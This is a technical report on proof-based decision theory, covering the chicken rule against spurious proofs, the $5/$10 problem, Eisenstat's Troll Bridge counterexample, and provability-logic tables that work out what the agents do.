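An agent with a finite search is a program that halts, so PA proves what it returns. The agent can at most avoid finding such a proof before it decides. Nesov shows how to arrange this when the lengths of the non-spurious proofs are known.

Let L be the length of the longer of the two honest proofs, one for each bill. If the agent checks proofs in order of length, it will have found both by length L, so only spurious proofs no longer than L can mislead it. If there were such a spurious proof about the $10, joining it to the honest one would give a proof of "A() ≠ 10" only a few lines longer than 2L. The agent therefore begins by checking all proofs up to a length somewhat above 2L, and if any of them shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action. If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less.

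This gives the same guarantee as the oracle, but the designer has to know L. A commenter called endoself pointed out that the limit on the first search is part of the agent's code, so raising it changes the agent and may make proofs about the agent longer. L would then grow along with the limit that is supposed to exceed it. This can't happen with the two bills, because the honest proofs don't involve the agent's code. Nesov agreed that it could happen elsewhere, and that the method needs a bound on L that still holds once the limit is set.

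The rule blocks only unconditional predictions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, "I cooperate" has to be unprovable within the agent's search, but "if I cooperate, so does my twin" can remain provable, which is what the agent needs. Nesov wondered whether an agent could gain from making other facts unpredictable in the same way. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor so weak that the agent can simulate it, the agent can find out what the predictor decided and then take both boxes regardless. The predictor therefore has to expect two boxes, and the agent gets little money. Nesov suggested that the agent take both boxes if it proves, within a small number of steps, that the predictor expects it to take one. A sound search would then never find that proof, and the agent might stay simple enough for the predictor to foresee that it takes one box. Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't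 still expect two boxes. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents that it should make unpredictable. Nesov had not proved that the idea works and listed it as an open problem.

### Trying the highest utility first

Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, has no separate line for the chicken rule. For the two bills it looks like this:

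```
A():  for u = 10, then 5, then 0:
          for each action a:
              if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", return a
      return some default action
```

If PA proves "A() ≠ 5", it also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". Since 10 is the highest utility, the agent comes to this conditional in its first round and takes the $5, unless it has already accepted the $10 in that round. If it takes the $5, PA has proved a falsehood. The agent thus defies a proof that it won't take an action, as the explicit rule requires, because PA then also proves that the action yields the highest utility. Soares and Fallenstein use this to show that the agent gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. Either PA refutes none of the actions, and every conditional the agent finds is genuine, or the agent takes an action other than the refuted one that really does lead to the top outcome.

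The two forms of the repair differ in whether the agent can predict its own action. If the agent above checks the $10 before the $5, the oracle's first answer is yes, because "A() = 10 → U() = 10" follows from the code of U(). The agent stops there, and PA can verify every step. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows that PA proves which action an agent of this kind takes when the payoffs are 10 and 5. So PA also proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10", but the agent has already stopped searching. If the agent checks the $5 first, PA can't prove that the agent will leave the $5, provided PA is consistent, and the agent takes the $10 without being able to predict that it will.

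The agent chooses well in both orders. But in the first order, PA's conditionals can't be used to learn what taking the $5 would have yielded, because PA proves a conditional for every possible payoff. *Third-person counterfactuals* attributes such gaps to the lack of a chicken step, a rule that makes the agent take an action as soon as it proves that it won't.

### How far the guarantees reach

Slepnev proved his result for Newcomb's problem, where the chicken rule excludes spurious conditionals, so the agent takes one box. He notes that the proof also works for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs. More generally, if the formal system proves that one action is optimal, the agent takes it. But in games between different programs, PA may not prove any utility for some actions, and the agent gives up. One reader suggested assigning those actions a utility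 of 0. Slepnev agreed that the program would run but didn't want to call its choices optimal, since he had no good solution for those games.

Löb's theorem shows why some form of the rule is hard to avoid. Suppose PA proves □(A() ≠ a) → A() ≠ a, meaning that the agent would not take action a if PA proved that it wouldn't. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves A() ≠ a. The agent therefore never takes a, however much utility a would yield.

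Benson-Tilsen (2014) turns this into a theorem about the agent from the previous section, which tries possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. He asks which orders guarantee the best choice when the designer knows the actions and the possible utilities, but not which action yields which utility. Suppose utilities have no upper limit. Let f be the lowest of the numbers that the agent tries first for each action, and let a be the action for which it tries f first, with ties broken by the agent's own rule. Since utilities have no upper limit, there are worlds where another action, b, yields more than f. In such a world, if PA proves that the agent does not take a, the agent records f for a. For b it records either the true utility or the number it tries first for b, and neither ranks below f, so it does not take a. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore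 proves that the agent does not take a, and the agent misses a even if a yields a million times as much utility as b.

Every finite first guess is therefore too low in some world. To be safe, the search must start, for every action, with a symbol ∞ that ranks above all numbers. If PA refutes an action, the agent then assigns it ∞ and prefers it to any action with a finite value, which reproduces the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible utility, trying it first gives the same protection. The theorem covers only agents that use this simple kind of search, in worlds where PA can prove the utility of each action. MIRI announced the theorem in October 2014 with the first of these restrictions.

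Other results concern modal agents, whose behaviour can be described by formulas built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* begins with a theorem about the highest-first agent. The theorem applies to any problem for which PA can prove that the outcome depends only on the action, not on what sort of program took it. For every such problem there is a true sentence that, added to PA as an axiom, lets the agent get the best outcome any agent could get. The theorem is less impressive than it first sounds, because the sentence may simply state what each action leads to.

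The improved version compares the agent with a rival decision theory. If the agent's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what outcome follows, the agent does at least as well as the rival. As it works down the list of outcomes, it either reaches the proof about the rival's action or stops earlier, at an outcome at least as good. Fallenstein and Herreshoff found that a sufficiently strong assumption of consistency is enough, without any extra axioms describing the problem. An example is the assumption that PA is consistent, that PA plus this assumption is consistent, and so on up to some level. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

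The level needed depends on the problem, and no single agent is best at all of them. For any agent, one can write a world that runs a copy of it and pays $5 for making the same choice as the copy and $10 for making a different one. The payoff depends only on the action taken, yet the agent always gets $5, while a trivial program that always makes the other choice gets $10. Adding axioms produces a different agent, which can do well in this world, but the same construction gives another world where the new agent gets only $5.

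Another problem arises when something in the world tries to prove what the agent will do, because the outcome may then depend on more than the action. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that, in worlds with a predictor, a program that always takes the same action can outperform the agent, even if each of the agent's successive searches assumes that the theories used in the earlier ones are consistent.

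### What the rule costs

The most obvious drawback of the explicit rule is that the agent can't foresee its own choice. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doubts that the rule is stable. An agent that could edit its own code might delete the rule, and nobody had shown whether such an agent would. The rule doesn't extend easily to agents that work with probabilities. Still, he thinks limiting self-knowledge may be unavoidable for any agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

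Other critics doubt that the rule answers the original question of what would follow from an action the agent doesn't take. Chris Leong, in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, imagines an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. An observer can show from a brain scan that the agent will choose 5. To ask what would have happened if it had chosen 10, the observer has to suppose that it pictured a 10, although the scan shows a 5. The rule prevents this conflict in the agent's own reasoning, but the observer doesn't follow the rule and still needs an account of what the question means. The highest-first search has the same limit when it evaluates another program, such as the one that always returns Low.

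A commenter under Slepnev's post at first hoped for much more from the rule. If PA does not prove that the agent won't take an action, then PA plus the assumption that the agent takes it is a consistent theory, and one could read the action's consequences off that theory. The commenter soon found this less interesting, because one could get something similar by replacing the agent with an equivalent program too opaque for PA to analyse. But that would require finding every copy of the agent in the world, which was a large part of the problem that proof search was meant to solve.

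These consistent theories are also strange, since PA proves that if the repaired agent takes the $5, it does so because PA has proved that it won't. The agent's ordinary comparison favours the $10 unless something has gone wrong with the proofs, and in that case the chicken rule acts first. Asking what the $5 would bring therefore means imagining that PA has proved a falsehood. This does no harm with two bills, since U() pays $5 for the $5 bill whatever PA proves. *Troll Bridge* describes a world in which the payoff does depend on whether the agent's logic is sound, and where another Löbian proof makes the repaired agent go wrong.

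## The bridge example: how the repaired agent proves that crossing is fatal

An agent wants to get across a river. It can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade, which is worth 0. A troll lives under the bridge and will blow it up with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Being blown up is worth −10. For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA, so the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and □⊥ holds. Almost all mathematicians think PA is consistent, so the bridge looks safe. But the repaired agent proves that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed, so it wades.

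The example began without a river or a troll, as a counterexample in pure logic to a conjecture about the length of proofs.

### A conjecture about short proofs

If PA refutes a sentence φ, it proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ for any ψ, so provability alone can't show which of the two describes what would have happened. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine consequence of supposing φ. The $5/$10 problem makes this plausible, since the conditional that taking the $10 yields $10 has a shorter proof there than the spurious one. Garrabrant didn't define "much shorter" or "genuine consequence", and he claimed only that a much shorter proof is sufficient. Most participants thought at first that the conjecture couldn't be right, but after many failed attempts to refute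 it, they began to call it the "trolljecture".

Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample, which he simplified in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses these two programs:

```
U():  if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, the utility is 10
      if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, it is 0
      if A() = 2, it is 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
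      otherwise, return 2
```

This agent tries the highest utility first, like the full version, but without the unnecessary checks. Action 2 is sure to yield 5, so the agent only has to check whether it can prove that action 1 yields 10. Like the full version, it would take action 1 if it found a proof that it won't.

Eisenstat shows that PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". Slightly rearranged, the argument inside PA is:

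1. Suppose A() = 1. By the agent's code, its search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
2. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that the search succeeds. By following the agent's code, it then proves "A() = 1".
3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves "U() = 10".
4. By the code of U(), the utility is 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
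6. So U() returns 0.

PA doesn't prove the rival conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". If it did, the two conditionals together would imply "A() ≠ 1", so PA would prove that too. But PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1, because the agent's search then succeeds. So if PA proved "A() ≠ 1", it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

Since only one of the two conditionals has a proof, the conjecture implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. The same reasoning, applied to □⊥ instead of the utility, implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Both conclusions seem wrong. The agent in fact takes action 2 and gets 5, and since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to have yielded 10. Eisenstat allows that our beliefs about this imagined world might be spread over 0 and 10, but he still finds it surprising that a theory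 of counterfactuals would assign certainty to 0, the less intuitive outcome.

One could object that a proof that doesn't exist has no length to compare, so Eisenstat gives a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. The argument above still works, and the length of its proof grows only with the number of digits in n. PA now also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", because running the whole search shows that the agent takes action 2, and any conditional that starts from "A() = 1" then follows. But every proof of this conditional is longer than n. If there were a shorter one, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA, which also proves that action 1 yields 0, would be inconsistent. The conjecture again selects the 0, this time by comparing two proofs that exist. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a related measure based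 on proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

Eisenstat blames step 1, which he calls causally backwards. The successful search would cause the agent to take action 1, but in step 1 we infer the search's success from the action. This inference is logically valid, but it isn't what we usually mean when we ask what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1. CDT avoids such inferences by cutting the links between an action and its causes, and Eisenstat concludes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent.

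### The proof at the bridge

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, retold the example in 2019 in *Troll Bridge*. He credits all the results and most of the interpretation to Eisenstat, and attributes the troll story, with some doubt, to "Tsvi", presumably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The original version lacked the story, which made it hard to follow and hard to find for people who searched for the troll. In another version, in *musings on exploration*, the troll punishes agents whose crossing is a random experiment.

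In Demski's version, the world and the agent are:

```
U():  if A() = cross and □⊥, the utility is −10
      if A() = cross and not □⊥, it is 10
      if A() = wade, it is 0

A():  if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", cross
      if PA proves "A() = wade → U() = 10", wade
      if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0", cross
      if PA proves "A() = wade → U() = 0", wade
      otherwise, wade
```

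Let D, for disaster, be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The agent's proof of D goes as follows:

1. Suppose □D, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Since □D holds, PA also proves that crossing yields −10.
4. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
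6. We have shown that if □D holds and the agent crosses, the utility is −10. In other words, PA proves □D → D.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

Step 4 needs more justification than *Troll Bridge* gives it. The paper says that PA has proved 10 = −10 or 0 = −10, but PA has not yet proved more than two conditionals about crossing. These contradict each other only if the agent crosses, so together they imply "A() ≠ cross". In the $5/$10 problem, PA likewise proves two conflicting conditionals about the $10 and remains consistent.

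A reader of the post supplied the missing steps, which depend on the agent's code. If PA proves "A() ≠ cross", it also proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", the first sentence the agent looks for. PA can prove that it proves this sentence, so it can prove that the agent stops at its first line and crosses. PA then proves both "A() ≠ cross" and "A() = cross", so it is inconsistent. The argument works because the agent checks crossing first, and an agent that checks wading first crosses safely.

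Another reader found a gap in the way Demski arranged the proof. He applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, but the theorem needs PA to prove □X → X without further suppositions. Otherwise, we could suppose □X → X itself, for any X, and conclude X. If X is ⊥, the supposition □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so PA would refute its own consistency. That is, it would prove □⊥, which is false. The gap closes if we drop both suppositions before using the theorem, as in step 6, where the supposition that the agent crosses has become the "if" part of D.

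PA thus proves that crossing yields −10. From the code of U(), it also proves that wading yields 0. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove a higher utility for either action, so the agent reaches its fourth line and wades.

PA even proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, which is when the troll would blow up the bridge. If the agent crosses, then by D the utility is −10, and U() returns −10 only when □⊥ holds. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves the sentence in the agent's first line, and the agent crosses.

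The repair still keeps PA from proving that the agent won't cross. In the $5/$10 problem, an agent that takes the $10 despite a proof that it is worthless gets $10, so the proof's conclusion is false. At the bridge, an agent that crosses despite a proof of D is acting on an inconsistent theory. The troll punishes it for this, so D is true.

### What is wrong with staying off the bridge

Demski accepts the agent's decision but objects to its reasons. The safety of the bridge depends on PA's consistency, which PA can't prove, so he thinks it makes sense for an agent that acts only on proofs to stay off. But an agent that can't tell whether its logic is consistent should arguably be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and this one is certain that the bridge would blow up. The agent also reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. According to its conditionals, PA is inconsistent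 if the agent crosses and consistent if it wades, although PA's consistency doesn't depend on what the agent does.

A reader named Stuart suspected that the result depended on a detail of the agent's code. He argued that the proof would fail if the last line read "otherwise, cross", because the agent might then cross without having proved anything. This change makes no difference for the program above, because PA can prove that "A() = wade → U() = 0" is provable in PA, and therefore that the agent never gets past the fourth line. But Stuart's objection does apply to agents that cross whenever they find no proof either way, since their crossing need not indicate any inconsistency.

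Demski replies that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. He adds that if the agent crosses by default, the troll can instead blow up the bridge when PA is inconsistent or when the agent reaches its default. Demski says he hasn't checked the proof for this version in detail. If the proof works, the agent no longer seems to control the consistency of PA, but it still avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity. Demski finds the agent's argument for this conclusion circular.

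### Whether the agent reasons badly

Several readers thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. One paraphrased it: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. So I had better not cross. Demski accepts the paraphrase and concedes that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he doesn't find it obviously sane either.

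The paraphrase seems accurate as a description of the program, since PA proves that the agent crosses only if its logic is inconsistent. Another reader explained why it may still be the wrong way to choose. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause, not what crossing would reveal. Demski agrees and says this is the problem he is pointing at. It is also Eisenstat's diagnosis, applied to the bridge.

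The distinction is difficult to build into an agent that evaluates an action only by what PA proves to follow from it. One reader suggested giving logic a causal ordering, so that the agent would accept a proof about utility only if the proof showed that the action causes the utility. Someone else worried that this would also forbid good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might want to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. This reasoning seems sensible, but it also goes from the action back to its cause. The reply was that the agent doesn't need to reason this way, because PA proves by Löb's theorem that such a bridge is safe, without any reference to what the agent does.

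Readers also disputed whether the agent really treats the consistency of PA as under its control. One imagined someone who jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Another said that PA's consistency determines what the agent does, not the reverse. Demski means that the agent acts as if it had this control, in the same sense in which a defender of CDT accuses EDT of acting as if correlation were causation. He doesn't claim that the agent has any view about causes.

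Another reader defended the agent. If someone using PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense everything in the world has some control over whether PA is consistent. The agent's actions have the same kind of control, because PA is inconsistent if the agent does something its code implies it won't do. On this view, people find the agent's reasoning absurd only because they don't seriously believe that their own logic might be inconsistent.

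Demski thinks that this confuses two levels. PA proves that nothing is both true and false, so an agent that uses PA is sure that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling. But it doesn't know whether any proof in PA ends in a contradiction, which is a different sentence, about the codes of proofs. Demski has only indirect objections to an agent's believing that it could make PA inconsistent by doing something other than what PA proves it will do. It seems absurd to him that the bridge would definitely collapse, and more absurd that the agent thinks so, in a sense, just because it thinks so. Thinking this way also seems to him to lead to poor outcomes. The reader answered that an agent that acts only when sure of its own consistency will never act, and that this isn't the agent's fault, because no such certainty exists.

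Not knowing that PA is consistent doesn't fully justify the agent's conclusion. When Eisenstat first found the example, he considered making counterfactuals relative to what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, so for us crossing would lead to 10, while someone who knows only what PA proves might reasonably expect something else. But a lack of information should leave the result of crossing undecided in PA, and Eisenstat was puzzled that PA instead proves a definite, wrong answer.

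### The chess analogy

Demski tried to make the charge of circularity more concrete with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players move their queen into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. The player concludes that anyone who makes this move, themselves included, will probably make a mistake and lose the checkmate, so they leave the queen where it is.

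This player judged the move by what making it would indicate about the player. In Demski's view, we can't tell whether a move is foolish until we have worked out its consequences, and we mustn't assume while working them out that making the move would make us fools. Otherwise, we might avoid a move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because we avoid it.

The reader arguing with Demski didn't accept that this is always a mistake. The reader argued that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful after a few dumb moves. Such a player can also plan ahead to be wary of moves that look especially good to dumb players and turn out especially badly for them. The reader asked for a game like chess in which an agent that requires proofs would reason as Demski described and do worse than some other agent. Demski replied that the troll could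 be the opponent, who lets a strategy succeed only if the player chose it for a good reason. This is the bridge problem again in the form of a chess game, and Demski guessed that it wasn't what the reader wanted.

Demski eventually conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect more dumb moves after a dumb-looking one, and that the reasoning at the bridge makes sense too if it is as similar to this as he had suggested. But he still held that the inference is a mistake if the move looks dumb only because it would lead to dumb moves later, and it would lead to them only because it is a dumb move. In that case, nothing apart from the argument itself counts against the move. He admitted that he had no natural example of someone reasoning this way.

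It is unclear whether the agent at the bridge makes this mistake. The proof of D assumes in its first step that PA proves D, and Löb's theorem removes the assumption. Every proof that uses the theorem has this form, including ones whose conclusions nobody objects to, such as the proof that two programs will cooperate. A more specific defence is that the agent has an independent reason to distrust crossing, because an agent that requires proof and can't prove its own consistency would take the risk only if something had gone wrong. Demski could imagine accepting this defence, so he moved the argument to agents that use probabilities. Those agents could cross as a calculated risk, and he thinks the reasoning is clearly wrong for them.

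### Whether the troll is fair

Defenders of proof-based decision theory have argued that the agent can reasonably believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent. The agent would then not be crossing for a bad reason, and the troll would be punishing it unfairly. Demski calls this the crux of the argument. His view on whether the problem counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether he thinks this belief is unreasonable.

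The answer also depends on what counts as a dumb reason. One reader suggested that an agent has a bad reason for crossing if crossing is provably bad in the agent's own logic. With this definition, an argument like the one above applies to almost any agent, whatever theory of counterfactuals it uses. Demski objects that the definition assumes what the example is supposed to test, namely that an agent should judge its actions by what can be proved about them. He doesn't think one definition can work for every agent. The troll should punish something that defenders of the particular decision theory would themselves consider bad reasoning. Inconsistency meets this condition for an agent that trusts proofs.

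The troll also has to be matched to the theory in which the agent searches for proofs. If the agent used PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it would prove that this bridge is safe, and it would cross. But the troll could then watch for an inconsistency in the stronger theory. The agent can't prove that the stronger theory is consistent, so by the same argument it would not cross.

Demski's 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The first is whether the agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. If it refused only because it already thought PA was probably inconsistent, its refusal would be reasonable. The second is whether it still seems to us that the agent could cross safely if it chose to. A troll that blew up everyone who had no record of safe crossings would fail this test, since nobody could ever acquire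 one, and avoiding that bridge would be sensible.

The purely logical problem passes the first test, because D is a theorem and the agent has no initial opinions that could change it. The second test is harder to apply. PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses would get 10, and in that sense crossing is safe. But a defender of the agent can reply that this is a different program. The agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent, and for an agent like that the bridge isn't safe. To say that the agent could just cross, we have to imagine it acting differently while PA stays consistent, and proof-based decision theory doesn't provide a way to do that.

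### The Smoking Lesion comparison

Philosophers have long argued over a similar complaint about EDT. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and tends to give them cancer. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. This advice seems wrong to many people, since giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion.

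*Troll Bridge* compares the bridge problem to the smoking lesion problem. In both, the agent may have an internal defect, which is a lesion in one and an inconsistent logic in the other. The defect would make the agent more inclined to smoke or cross, and would also cause the harm, through cancer or through the troll. The agent therefore decides against the action, even though the action doesn't cause the defect. Demski isn't satisfied with the usual set-up of the smoking lesion problem, and has come to think of the bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

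The comparison suggests that proof-based decision theory is a version of EDT. A proof-based agent adds "I take this action" to its axioms and looks for what follows, so it treats its own action as an observation, as an EDT agent does. An agent can infer the causes of what it observes as well as the effects, which is how the agent at the bridge reasons from its own crossing to an inconsistency in PA.

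Eisenstat presented the bridge as an argument for CDT, which would let the agent suppose that it crosses without changing its beliefs about PA. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski was sceptical of this argument for a long time because it seemed to need an account of what causes what in logic, which he doubted anyone could supply. He was also cautious about the comparison with EDT, and wrote that an analogy with the Smoking Lesion shouldn't convince anyone until they have seen an agent that really uses EDT fail the bridge problem.

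## Both problems calculated in provability logic

Whether the agent crosses the bridge depends on details that are easy to overlook in a verbal argument, such as which action it checks first, but we can check the arguments by calculation. The programs in both problems act only on what PA proves about actions and utilities, so we can describe them with sentences that contain only □ and the ordinary logical connectives. For such sentences, a small table shows what is true and what PA can prove.

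### The level method

The standard system of provability logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its characteristic axiom is □(□X → X) → □X, which is Löb's theorem stated inside PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. A program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula, but no program can determine whether PA proves a given sentence in every case.

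Logicians usually test formulas of GL on branching trees of "possible worlds". If a sentence has no variables, only a world's height in the tree matters, so a single chain of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on is enough. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same chain to study contests between programs. There are four rules:

- ⊥ holds at no level, and "and", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each level.
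- □X holds at level n if X holds at every level below n.
- PA proves X if X holds at every level.
- X is true if it holds from some level on.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every sentence of the form □X holds there, including □⊥. This level represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at level 0, so PA is consistent. But □□⊥ holds at level 1, so PA proves its own inconsistency and is therefore unsound.

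To describe the higher levels, let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. At level n, PA+n is inconsistent but the weaker theories are consistent. If PA is sound, all these theories are consistent, so none of the levels describes the real situation. Higher levels describe milder failures of PA. The last rule works because if X holds from level n on, PA+n proves X. If PA is sound, the axioms of PA+n are all true, so X is true.

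This method makes Löb's theorem easy to see. Suppose that □X → X holds at every level. □X holds at level 0, so X does too. X then holds at every level below 1, so □X holds at level 1, and therefore X does too. The same step works at every higher level, so PA proves X.

We also need to translate the agent's code into a formula, which *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to do. For example, the agent at the bridge looks for proofs that crossing yields 10, that wading yields 10, that crossing yields 0 and that wading yields 0, in that order. Write C for "the agent crosses" and W for "the agent wades". Then C is equivalent to

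□(C → U() = 10) ∨ (¬□(W → U() = 10) ∧ □(C → U() = 0)).

The definition of C is circular, but C appears on the right side only inside a □. Whether a sentence starting with □ is true at a given level depends only on lower levels, so we can fill in the table from level 0 upward in only one way. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that, in general, whenever a sentence refers to itself only inside □, GL proves it equivalent to a sentence that doesn't refer to itself. For instance, a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

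### Modal agents and their software

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied this logic to programs that read each other's code. A modal agent, as the paper defines it, is a program whose choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent's choices against that program and against certain simpler ones. The paper's FairBot, like Critch's programs, cooperates only if it proves that the other player will, but it searches proofs of any length.

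When two FairBots meet, both cooperate at level 0, where every search succeeds. At level 1, PA therefore proves that each cooperates, so both cooperate there and at every higher level. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection seems just as consistent at first sight, but that the symmetry breaks because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

Against DefectBot, a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects at every higher level. So PA doesn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 does. This difference matters for PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and proves in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

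Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that works out what any two modal agents do against each other, and used it to check the results. *A primer on provability logic* recommends the same logic for proof-based decision theory, following a suggestion by Slepnev. It warns that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for all long formulas. The two authors' program was still efficient enough for the paper's examples. Sevilla wrote another program in the Wolfram Language and calls it hugely inefficient. The agents in the $5/$10 and bridge problems are simple enough to work out by hand.

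### The two bills

The calculations in the five tables below are original to this report. The first table is for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 yields x and the $10 yields y, with x greater than y. The possible pairs (x, y) are (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). The sentence for (5, 0) is the earlier P, which is equivalent to "A() = 5". Each of the other two sentences is contradictory, so PA proves it only if PA proves everything. The agent therefore takes the $5 exactly when PA proves "A() = 5".

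| Level | Does PA prove "A() = 5"? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, like everything else | Take $5 | 5 |
| 1 | Yes | Take $5 | 5 |
| 2 and above | Yes | Take $5 | 5 |

The agent takes the $5 at every level, so PA proves that it does. Since it doesn't take the $10 at any level, every conditional that begins "if A() = 10" holds at every level. PA therefore proves that taking the $10 would yield 0, that it would yield 10, and that it would yield a million.

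The next agent follows the explicit chicken rule and checks the $5 before the $10.

| Level | What decides the choice | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PA proves "A() ≠ 5" | Take $5 | 5 |
| 1 | PA proves "A() ≠ 10" | Take $10 | 10 |
| 2 and above | PA refutes neither action, and 10 is more than 5 | Take $10 | 10 |

At level 1, PA proves "A() ≠ 10" because the agent takes the $5 at level 0. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the $10 before it compares any utilities. From level 2 on, the agent has taken each bill at some lower level and received its face value, so PA can prove only a utility of 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10. At these levels, the agent takes the $10 because its utility is higher. "A() = 10" is true because it holds from level 1 on, but PA doesn't prove it because it fails at level 0.

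If the agent checks the $10 first, it takes the $10 at level 0, the $5 at level 1, and the $10 from level 2 on. At level 1, PA is consistent but unsound, a case Slepnev missed in his first argument for the chicken rule.

### The bridge, with crossing checked first

The formula above is this agent's. The troll can blow up the bridge only at level 0, because □⊥ holds at no other level.

| Level | First sentence on the agent's list that PA proves | Action | Utility |
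|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crossing yields 10 | Cross | −10 |
| 1 | Wading yields 10 | Wade | 0 |
| 2 and above | Wading yields 0 | Wade | 0 |

At level 0, the agent accepts the first sentence on its list and crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge. Because of this explosion, PA can't prove at any higher level that crossing yields 10. At level 1, PA still proves that wading yields 10, because the agent hasn't waded at any lower level. After the agent wades and receives 0, only the last sentence on the list remains.

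The agent crosses only at level 0, where the utility is −10, so "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10" holds at every level, and PA proves it. The Löbian derivation reached the same conclusion, and the table shows that the derivation is correct for this agent once we add the steps missing from *Troll Bridge*.

### The bridge, with wading checked first

Now suppose that the agent checks wading before crossing for each utility, and that nothing else changes.

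| Level | First sentence on the agent's list that PA proves | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wading yields 10 | Wade | 0 |
| 1 and above | Crossing yields 10 | Cross | 10 |

This agent does not cross at the one level where the troll would blow up the bridge. PA has a short proof that crossing yields 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that wading yields 10, and the agent would stop at its first line and wade. So if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

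PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is consistent. It doesn't prove that the agent crosses, so the agent hasn't proved that PA is consistent. If the agent instead checks crossing before its other actions, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

### Whether the result depends on the agent's code

Stuart Armstrong, who asked about the agent's last line, suspected that the result depends on how the agent is written, and the tables support this. But neither version of the agent reaches its last line, and the detail that matters is the order of the checks.

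The commenters under *Troll Bridge* missed this. Armstrong described a more general agent that tries a range of utilities, and wrote that the order of the actions didn't matter. Demski replied with an argument meant to show that the proof of disaster still works, and Armstrong accepted it. But adding utilities above 10 or between 0 and 10 to the list doesn't change what either version of the agent does at any level, so the agent that checks wading first still crosses safely.

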